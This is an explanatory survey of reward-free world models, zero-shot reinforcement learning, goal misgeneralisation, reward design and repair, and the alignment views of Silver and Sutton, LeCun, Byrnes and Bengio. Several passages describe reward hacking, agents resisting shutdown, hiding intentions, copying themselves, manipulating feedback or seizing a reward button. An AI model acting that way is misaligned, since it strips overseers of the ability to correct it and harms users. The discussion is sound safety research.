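Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, left actions out of the first stage altogether. Their model, from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in gaps. The program hides parts of a clip $y$, leaving an incomplete version $x$. An encoder $E$ turns $x$ into features, and a predictor $P$ uses them to predict the features of the hidden parts. Training minimises the error

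$$\big\|P(E(x)) - \bar E(y)\big\|_1$$

over the hidden parts, where $\bar E$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences.

Predicting features instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, as in the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues. But the model could also make prediction perfect by giving every video the same features, which would be useless. To prevent this collapse, training adjusts the encoder and predictor but never directly adjusts $\bar E$ to make its features easier to predict. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the approach as a shift from generating the future to predicting its relevant parts.

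In the second stage, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Each frame came with the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the change in these values from one frame to the next served as the action. The predictor learned to predict the features of the next frame after each action. The training used no rewards or task labels, and the roughly 23,000 recordings included both successes and failures. Failed grasps are still useful for training a world model, although a policy trained to imitate the recordings would learn to repeat them.

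### Planning towards a photograph

To use the world model, a person supplies a goal image, and the encoder turns it into features $h_g$. If $h$ stands for the features of the current image, the planner looks for actions that minimise

$$\big\|P(h, a_1, \dots, a_T) - h_g\big\|_1$$

The planner draws 800 candidate plans at random, keeps those with the best predicted results and draws new candidates near them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for a world model that generates video.

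Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation on over a million robot recordings and then on the full collection that V-JEPA 2's robot videos came from. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
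|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are impressive results for a robot in an unfamiliar room with no task-specific training. But for picking up and placing, a person had already done part of the planning by giving the robot three photographs to work toward, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The robot spent four steps on the first, ten on the second and four on the third. At 16 seconds a step, planning one attempt took nearly five minutes.

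The extra photographs were necessary because the planner looked only one step ahead. To put a mug in the sink, an arm may first have to move away from its position in the goal image to fetch the mug, and the benefit of that move doesn't appear within one step. Looking further ahead takes far more computation, because ten possible actions per step give $10^{18}$ sequences of 18 steps. Prediction errors also build up along each sequence.

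The system was also sensitive to camera position. When the robot's base was out of view, the model couldn't reliably infer which direction in the image corresponded to which movement of the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout.

### Learning to predict and act together

V-JEPA 2 learns its visual features before it learns the effects of actions, so those features may leave out something that matters for control. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) trains all parts of its model together. The model has about 17 million parameters, compared with a billion in V-JEPA 2's encoder. It learns to predict the features of future images and to produce the recorded actions from the same features. Another term in the training objective keeps the features spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, which prevents collapse.

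To plan, LeWAM uses its policy to generate several action sequences and its world model to predict where each would lead. It then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted features closer to the goal's and picks the best sequence. LeWorldModel, an earlier model of the same kind, starts from random actions instead. In simulation, LeWAM raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks. It also planned about 32 times as fast.

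"Longer" here means that the goal image came 100 steps, or five to ten seconds, after the starting point in a recording. Results varied widely around the average: LeWAM succeeded 82% of the time when moving a cube but only 3.3% of the time on a button puzzle. All the goals also came from recordings, so each was a situation that somebody had already reached from the same starting point.

Much of the gain seems to come from the policy rather than the planning. The policy alone succeeded 86.7% of the time on four of the tasks. LeWorldModel had no learned policy to propose good actions, and many of the recordings came from people or scripted programs that could already do the task.

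Fu and colleagues also found a fault in a standard success check. The check counted a cube task as solved if the cube was within four centimetres of its target, and a robot that did nothing passed 42.7% of the time when goals were 25 steps away. They added a condition on the gripper's position, which cut this to 2.7%. On another task, hanging a tool, doing nothing still succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for LeWAM.

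On real robots, LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a much larger general-purpose model. These trials used LeWAM's policy without goal images or planning, so they don't show whether the large gains from planning carry over to real robots. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different model, also called LeWAM, and lists slow planning and the need for a goal as its weaknesses. That model has not yet been applied to real-world data.

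### Preparing for any reward

A goal image can't express a task such as "keep the mug away from the edge". *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) presents a method that prepares an agent for any reward function and needs no planning once the reward is given. The method relies on the fact, used earlier in the theorem about hackable proxies, that a policy's expected return is its visit counts multiplied by the rewards. The visit counts don't depend on the reward, so an agent can learn them in advance.

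Let $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of visits to situation $s'$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted. The method learns many policies at once, each labelled by a list of numbers $z$. It also learns two networks, $F$ (forward) and $B$ (backward), such that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the data in situation $s'$. Roughly, $F$ describes where an action leads and $B$ describes how the agent can get to a situation. When somebody supplies a reward $r$, the program averages over the data to get

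$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,]$$

The return from an action is then

$$\sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

and the agent picks the action for which this is highest. If the networks are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for the reward.

### A mug in three places

Suppose a mug can be on the counter, in the sink or in the cupboard. When the mug is on the counter, the robot can move it to the sink or the cupboard, or wait. Once the mug is in the sink or cupboard, it stays there. The data contains each situation equally often, and the discount factor is 0.9.

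Let $B$ be (3, 0, 0) for the counter, (0, 3, 0) for the sink and (0, 0, 3) for the cupboard. The 3 cancels each place's one-third share of the data, so $F$ is the list of discounted visits and $z$ is the list of the three rewards.

| Action with the mug on the counter | Visits to counter | Visits to sink | Visits to cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to sink | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Move to cupboard | 1 | 0 | 9 |
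| Wait, then move to sink | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Wait for ever | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the owner wants the mug in the sink, $z$ is (0, 1, 0). Moving it there scores 9, moving it to the cupboard scores 0, and waiting a step first scores 8.1, so the robot moves it to the sink at once. If the owner wants it left alone, $z$ is (1, 0, 0). Waiting scores 10 and either move scores 1, so the robot waits. The robot needs no further training to switch between the two goals.

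The table has two rows for waiting because the visits that follow depend on what the policy does next, which is why $F$ takes $z$ as an input. The robot can learn these numbers from single recorded steps, much as in temporal-difference learning. For instance, if the robot waits and then moves the mug to the sink on the next step, the sink visits after waiting are 0.9 times the 9 visits that follow the move. The training program picks values of $z$ at random, so it needs no rewards.

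Now suppose $B$ consists of only two numbers: (0, 0) for the counter, (3, 0) for the sink and (0, 3) for the cupboard. A reward for leaving the mug on the counter gives $z = (0, 0)$, so every action scores 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method treats any reward unrelated to $B$ as zero. When they tested the method on the game Ms. Pac-Man from pixels, they let $B$ depend only on the player's position. This makes learning easier, but somebody has to decide in advance which aspects of the world a reward can depend on.

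### How many rewards fit

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact solution needs at least as many numbers in $B$ as there are pairs of situations and actions. Three are enough in the mug example because its rewards depend only on the situation. For a camera and a smoothly moving arm, the required number is infinite. With fewer numbers than required, the error for some rewards can be arbitrarily large. In the two-number example, a reward of 1,000 for leaving the mug alone is worth 10,000, but the robot estimates its value at 0.

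Training is also a problem, because $F$ describes where a policy leads and the policy chooses its actions using $F$, so each keeps changing the other. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a world with three situations and three actions, arranged like the mug example. After 100,000 training steps, the method still hadn't settled on an exact solution, which shows that the theory's assumption of perfect training can fail even in a tiny world. The remaining errors were modest, about 0.04 in the scaled visit counts, so the experiment doesn't show that the method chooses bad actions.

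Their alternative learns the visit counts of a single policy, the one that produced the recordings, and then chooses the best first step for each reward. In the same world, its errors fell below one in ten million. But it scores each action by what the recorded agent usually did afterwards. If that agent often dropped mugs, picking one up may get a low score even though a careful robot could do it safely.

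The simpler method did better than the original in eight of ten groups of simulated tasks. For a four-legged robot, the average score rose from 246 to 645. With image input, the success rate rose from 12% to 14% for moving a cube and from 13% to 16% for handling several objects, but both differences were within the variation between runs.

### Results from pixels

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta et al., 2025) combines visit prediction with features like those of V-JEPA 2. One encoder encodes the current image for the policy, and another encodes situations for expressing rewards. A predictor estimates the total of the second encoder's features over the situations each policy will visit. To specify a task, a person labels some recorded situations with rewards, and the program finds the $z$ that fits them best.

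The table compares TD-JEPA with the forward-backward method, using only images as input. Neither method trained further after receiving the reward.

| Simulated tasks | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Movement, average score out of 1,000 | 456 | 629 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 77% | 75% |
| Move one cube | 62% | 68% |
| Move two cubes | 1% | 3% |
| Several objects, including a drawer | 4% | 14% |
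| 3×3 button puzzle | 3% | 2% |

TD-JEPA is clearly better on the movement tasks, where the data came from agents that had explored widely. Its advantage is small on the other tasks, which used recordings with much narrower coverage. Both methods almost always fail at the button puzzle, although the best goal-reaching method in the comparison described earlier solved a 3×3 puzzle from the same benchmark 85% of the time. Preparing for every reward seems to reduce performance considerably on difficult tasks.

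The scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Bagatella and colleagues tuned each method separately, while Zheng and colleagues rewrote TD-JEPA from scratch and gave all methods the same settings where possible. Working from images, the rewritten TD-JEPA moved a single cube only 13% of the time. A designer should test these methods on the intended robot before relying on any ranking.

In a follow-up, *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (October 2026) change how the second encoder represents rewards. They point out that fewer than 1% of situations may earn a reward, so if every feature varies all the time, some will match those few rewards by coincidence. They add one line of code that encourages the encoder to represent each situation with only a few strong features. With exact measurements instead of images, this raised the average movement score from 661 to 714 and the success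 rate on the other tasks from 38.0% to 48.4%.

In the less ambitious *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns from recordings without rewards, then practises briefly with the new reward before it has to perform. The practice lets it correct mistakes that recordings alone can't reveal, but a kitchen robot would again be practising among real glasses it could break.

### What recordings leave out

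V-JEPA 2's robot data describes the gripper with seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open. Neither these numbers nor the video shows force, so the planner may not be able to tell a grip that holds a glass from one about to crush it.

Recordings also contain few accidents. V-JEPA 2's training data included about 134,000 hours of tutorials, and people who film tutorials usually show the method working. Robot logs leave out fewer failures, but the datasets are much smaller. In 23,000 recordings, an accident that happens once in 10,000 attempts would appear about twice, which gives a network very little to learn from.

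A reward supplied later is also less effective if the recordings contain no accidents. In the forward-backward method, $z$ is an average over the data. If no recording contains a broken mug, a penalty for broken mugs adds nothing to that average, however large the penalty is. Touati and Ollivier also suggest expressing a prohibition by subtracting the $B$ of a forbidden situation from that of the goal. But $B$ is unlikely to be accurate for a situation unlike anything in its training data.

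A new reward can also lead the agent away from the situations in the recordings. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent's estimates are unreliable there and that it tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates. Their correction uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate the ratio between how often a policy would visit each situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy would spend 20% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 200. The program then searches for a $z$ with a high estimated return and no such extreme ratios. This improved results on several simulated benchmarks without retraining the networks.

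The correction resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for deviating from a base policy. An untrained robot has no base policy, but recordings of competent people or robots can provide one. However, the robot may then avoid a safe and useful action because it isn't in the recordings.

### Exploiting the model's mistakes

A planner that searches a learned model for the best result also selects for plans that the model overrates. Suppose 800 plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will seem about 3.2 better than it really is. Searching through more plans makes this overestimate larger.

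A policy trained inside the model has even more opportunity to find such mistakes. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned version of the shooting game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from forming fireballs, but this doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that the agent couldn't rely on such tricks.

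The 2025 and 2026 systems limit the problem in several ways. Assran and colleagues cap each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in the data. Fu and colleagues penalise plans that stray far from what their policy proposed. Both systems also take a new picture and replan after a few actions at most, which soon reveals any wrong prediction. This works well if the arm misses a mug and can try again, but not if it has already crushed a glass.

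## Supplying the goal after training

V-JEPA 2's world model predicts the effects of a robot's actions, and a person sets the robot's goal by supplying a photograph. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate learning what actions do from learning what to aim for. In CoastRunners, for example, the agent learned to steer the boat and to circle the lagoon in the same training run, from the same score.

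Giving an agent its goal only after training could make it safer. During training, the agent has no task reward to exploit. A model trained only to predict what happens in CoastRunners would learn that the targets reappear, but it would get no reward for circling them. People can also examine the agent before giving it a task. For example, they could check what a kitchen robot's world model predicts when the gripper squeezes a glass, and correct a wrong prediction before the robot handles a real glass. A model without a goal also has no reason to behave differently during a test, because passing wouldn't help it achieve anything.

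Mistakes in the goal also become easier to fix. The forward-backward robot in the previous section could switch from moving a mug to leaving it alone as soon as it received a different reward. An agent trained on a single task would have to practise again, and might keep some of the behaviour it learned from the faulty reward.

This argument works well for models that only learn to predict recordings. It is weaker for agents that explore, because their intrinsic reward is also a proxy that they can exploit. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to resist being switched off even before anyone gives it a task.

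### Wrong goals, malicious goals and old habits

A reward supplied later can be just as wrong as one supplied at the start. Suppose the owner uses the mug rule from the first section, which a thrown mug can satisfy. Carrying the mug takes 40 steps and throwing it takes 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying is worth $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$ and throwing is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. A robot learning from scratch might never discover throwing, but a pretrained robot that has already learned how objects fly could throw the mug on its first attempt. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited some faulty rewards that smaller ones didn't, and pretraining is another way to make an agent more capable.

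The same skills also serve any goal, including a malicious one. In the forward-backward method, the list $z$ that specifies the task is an average over the rewards, so reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of $z$. Someone could turn a reward for keeping glasses away from the edge of the counter into a reward for pushing them off by adding a minus sign. The robot would be bad at this if its training data contained no falling glasses, but then it would also be bad at preventing falls. Examining the robot in advance can show what it can do but not who will use it, so the owner has to control who can set its goals.

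Pretraining can also leave a policy with unwanted habits. METRA's four-legged robot learned to move by rolling, and a policy built on that skill would roll towards any goal. Rajeswar and colleagues discarded their robot arm's exploration policy for a similar reason, but discarding a policy also removes any useful skills it contained.

### The coin at the end of the level

Agents trained with a reward from the start can also carry a habit into a new situation and pursue the wrong goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent sees the screen's pixels, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.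 When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. It differs from reward hacking because the reward here was correct and the agent scored badly on it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour the first.

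Parts of the same agent even learned different goals. Besides its policy, the agent had a network that estimated future reward. These estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to go right rather than to get to the wall.

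An agent that only runs right still collects many coins by accident, which can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin on 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. It sometimes jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But a designer has to know which coincidence to remove from training, which was easy with one coin and one wall but would be much harder in a kitchen.

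Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's results, but when it used methods based on its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

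Reward-free training might do better on this point. Training a model to predict future images encourages it to represent the coin, whether or not the coin earns a reward. But the ambiguity can return when someone supplies the goal. If the owner labels 100 recordings as successes and the mug is in the left-hand basin in all of them, "in the sink" and "in the left-hand basin" fit the labels equally well. Adding a few recordings with the mug in the other basin at least takes much less work than retraining the robot.

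### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The engineer has thought only about grass and dirt, so the reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

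Their method describes each course of action by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps taken on grass, and multiplies each feature by a weight. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants and $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

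Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that the written reward produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

Suppose a designer tests the mug robot in a kitchen without glasses, with a reward of 10 for delivering the mug and −1 for each step. No glasses can break there, so the tests provide no information about the weight on broken glasses, which could be −10, 0 or 10. In a new kitchen, the short route takes 5 steps and breaks a glass, while the long route takes 8 steps and breaks none. The literal reward is 5 for the short route and 2 for the long one. But a cautious robot compares the lowest plausible reward for each route, −5 for the short one and 2 for the long one, and takes the long route.

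Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. They also avoided it when they had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that knew only the familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

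Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The method also requires a lot of computation and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. But it fits well with reward-free training, because it needs a model of the environment that doesn't include a reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining these as evidence about the true reward.

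### Correcting a reward with comparisons

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called preference-based reward repair, starts from a faulty reward and learns a correction $g$ from people's choices:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The program trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person its runs alongside runs from a reference policy, which doesn't have to perform well. The person picks the better run in each pair. The program then adjusts $g$ to fit these choices and repeats the process.

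For the mug, the faulty reward gives 0.90 for a throw and 0.67 for a careful delivery. Under the same preference formula as in Motif, this implies a 44% chance that a person would prefer the delivery. If the correction subtracts 2 from the throw's reward, the chance rises to 85%. Adding 2 to the delivery's reward would have the same effect, but the method is designed to favour lowering the reward for the worse run. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Both rules suit proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, which is the usual problem in reward hacking.

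The researchers tested the method in the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulations. After two corrections, its policies were substantially better than every alternative in three simulations and matched the best alternative in traffic. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative and outperformed the reference policy in all four. The method still worked when the reference policy was random, which matters for a robot with no existing behaviour worth copying.

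These are strong results, but the choices came from a program that knew the true reward rather than from people. In the glucose simulation, longer training on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse. The method also can't correct a fault until the agent has exploited it. That is fine in a simulator, but in a real kitchen someone would have to see the robot do something like throw a mug before the fault could be corrected.

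### Why behaviour alone can't reveal preferences

A robot might instead watch its owner and work out what they want, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without assumptions about how people make decisions.

They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. Suppose the owner always puts used mugs in the sink. At least three explanations fit:

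- The owner wants mugs in the sink and acts sensibly.
- The owner wants mugs kept out of the sink and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The owner doesn't want anything and puts mugs in the sink automatically.

Any reward fits any behaviour, because for every reward there is a planner that produces that behaviour. Watching the owner in more kitchens doesn't help, because all three explanations would still fit even if the robot could predict everything the owner would ever do.

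Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what the owner wants from its exact opposite.

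The automatic explanation may even be simpler than the true one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the owner's behaviour, and this one contains little else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though only as a conjecture, that a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases would need a longer program. The result about the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it assumes a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

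The proof still allows a robot to learn goals from behaviour if we add an assumption, such as that people usually do what serves their goals. This rules out the reversed reward, and people often make similar assumptions about each other. But the assumption is hard to get right. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner leaves a mug at the edge of the counter on 90% of mornings if they like it there, and on 10% if they don't. Starting from even odds, after ten mornings in a row the odds that the owner likes it there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. If the owner leaves it there only because they are half asleep every morning, the robot will still put mugs back at the edge. Inverse reward design also relies on an assumption about human error, specifically about the mistakes designers make.

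### Silver and Sutton: rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect powerful agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from an expert's opinion of an action before its effects are known. An agent that depends on such opinions can't discover strategies the expert doesn't appreciate.

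A person would supply the goal in ordinary words. For "improve my fitness", a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. That combination would then be adjusted using the user's feedback on how satisfied they are, so the feedback is the top-level goal and the measurements are a means to it. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step, for example by showing concern before a factory agent turned all the Earth's resources into paperclips. They also think slow physical experiments may limit how fast AI improves itself. They acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene and that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

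Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation.

### LeCun: a world model with built-in costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, and another part comes from a network that learns to predict future costs. V-JEPA 2 plans in a similar way, with the distance to a goal image as the cost.

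LeCun left Meta to pursue world models at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun believes large language models won't lead to real intelligence and that machines should learn about the physical world more the way children and animals do.

Fixing part of the cost in advance prevents an agent from changing that part by influencing its users. But a mistake in the fixed part remains until an engineer corrects it, and someone still has to express "don't hurt people" in terms of whatever the world model has learned.

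### Byrnes: neither plan solves alignment

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning, but argues that their plan for controlling it would fail. Byrnes earlier made a similar criticism of LeCun's proposal.

A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for the steps its user's counter records could force the user to exercise, or strap the counter to a paint shaker. If user feedback is part of the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture rewards something dangerous.

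Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's failures by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again. This approach stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, perhaps one modelled on human social instincts, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

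Much of the discussion below the post is about whether developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable AI. One commenter suggests they will, because nobody would want an agent that writes convincing but useless papers. AlphaZero avoided the problem because the rules of a board game are hard to cheat. Byrnes replies that people could press a reward button only when they are sure a project has worked, such as when the money is in the bank. This could produce very useful agents until one became able to seize the button. The commenter objects that protecting the button from such an agent would require much of the missing safety work.

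They also disagree about whether AI could do the remaining alignment research. The commenter is hopeful because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Byrnes doubts that this holds for alignment, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound.

Another commenter thinks the post gives too little attention to goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes answers that continued learning usually corrects it, because acting on a wrong goal brings a low reward. By this reasoning, the CoinRun agent would eventually learn to go back for the coin if its training continued with the coin in random places. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. The commenter replies that an advanced agent would protect its goals from further change and would face questions that its reward does not help it answer. The exception for irreversible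 actions is important for a kitchen robot, because a low reward cannot restore a broken glass.

### Bengio: a predictor that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues avoid supplying a goal at all by proposing a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and doesn't act in the world. They argue that powerful agents tend to preserve themselves, which can bring them into conflict with people. They doubt that imitating humans is any safer, because humans are agents too. A Scientist AI could help researchers and serve as a guardrail around systems that do act.

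A model without a goal keeps its advantages only as long as nobody adds one. Assran and colleagues turned a predictor into an agent by adding a planner, which is a small step compared with training the predictor. Bengio and colleagues outline ways to prevent agency from emerging unexpectedly, but a developer could also add it on purpose. As a guardrail, the predictor might block a robot's action if it predicted harm. Someone would then have to define harm, but that is a smaller job than defining every task.

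### Where the programmes disagree

Silver and Sutton disagree with Bengio and colleagues about whether advanced AI should act on its own. Silver and Sutton think an AI that doesn't test its ideas against the world will only repeat what people already know. Bengio and colleagues think people could get much of the scientific benefit from a system that makes predictions and leaves the actions to others. Byrnes, who is closer to Silver and Sutton, thinks highly capable AI probably needs long-term goals but regards this as bad news.

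LeCun would permanently fix some of the agent's costs, while Silver and Sutton would let feedback keep adjusting the reward. An adjustable reward is easier to correct, but it gives the agent a reason to manipulate whoever provides the feedback.

Byrnes disagrees most sharply with Silver and Sutton about how long correction by trial and error will work. Both sides expect it to work on today's agents, so successful corrections of those agents can't show which side is right.
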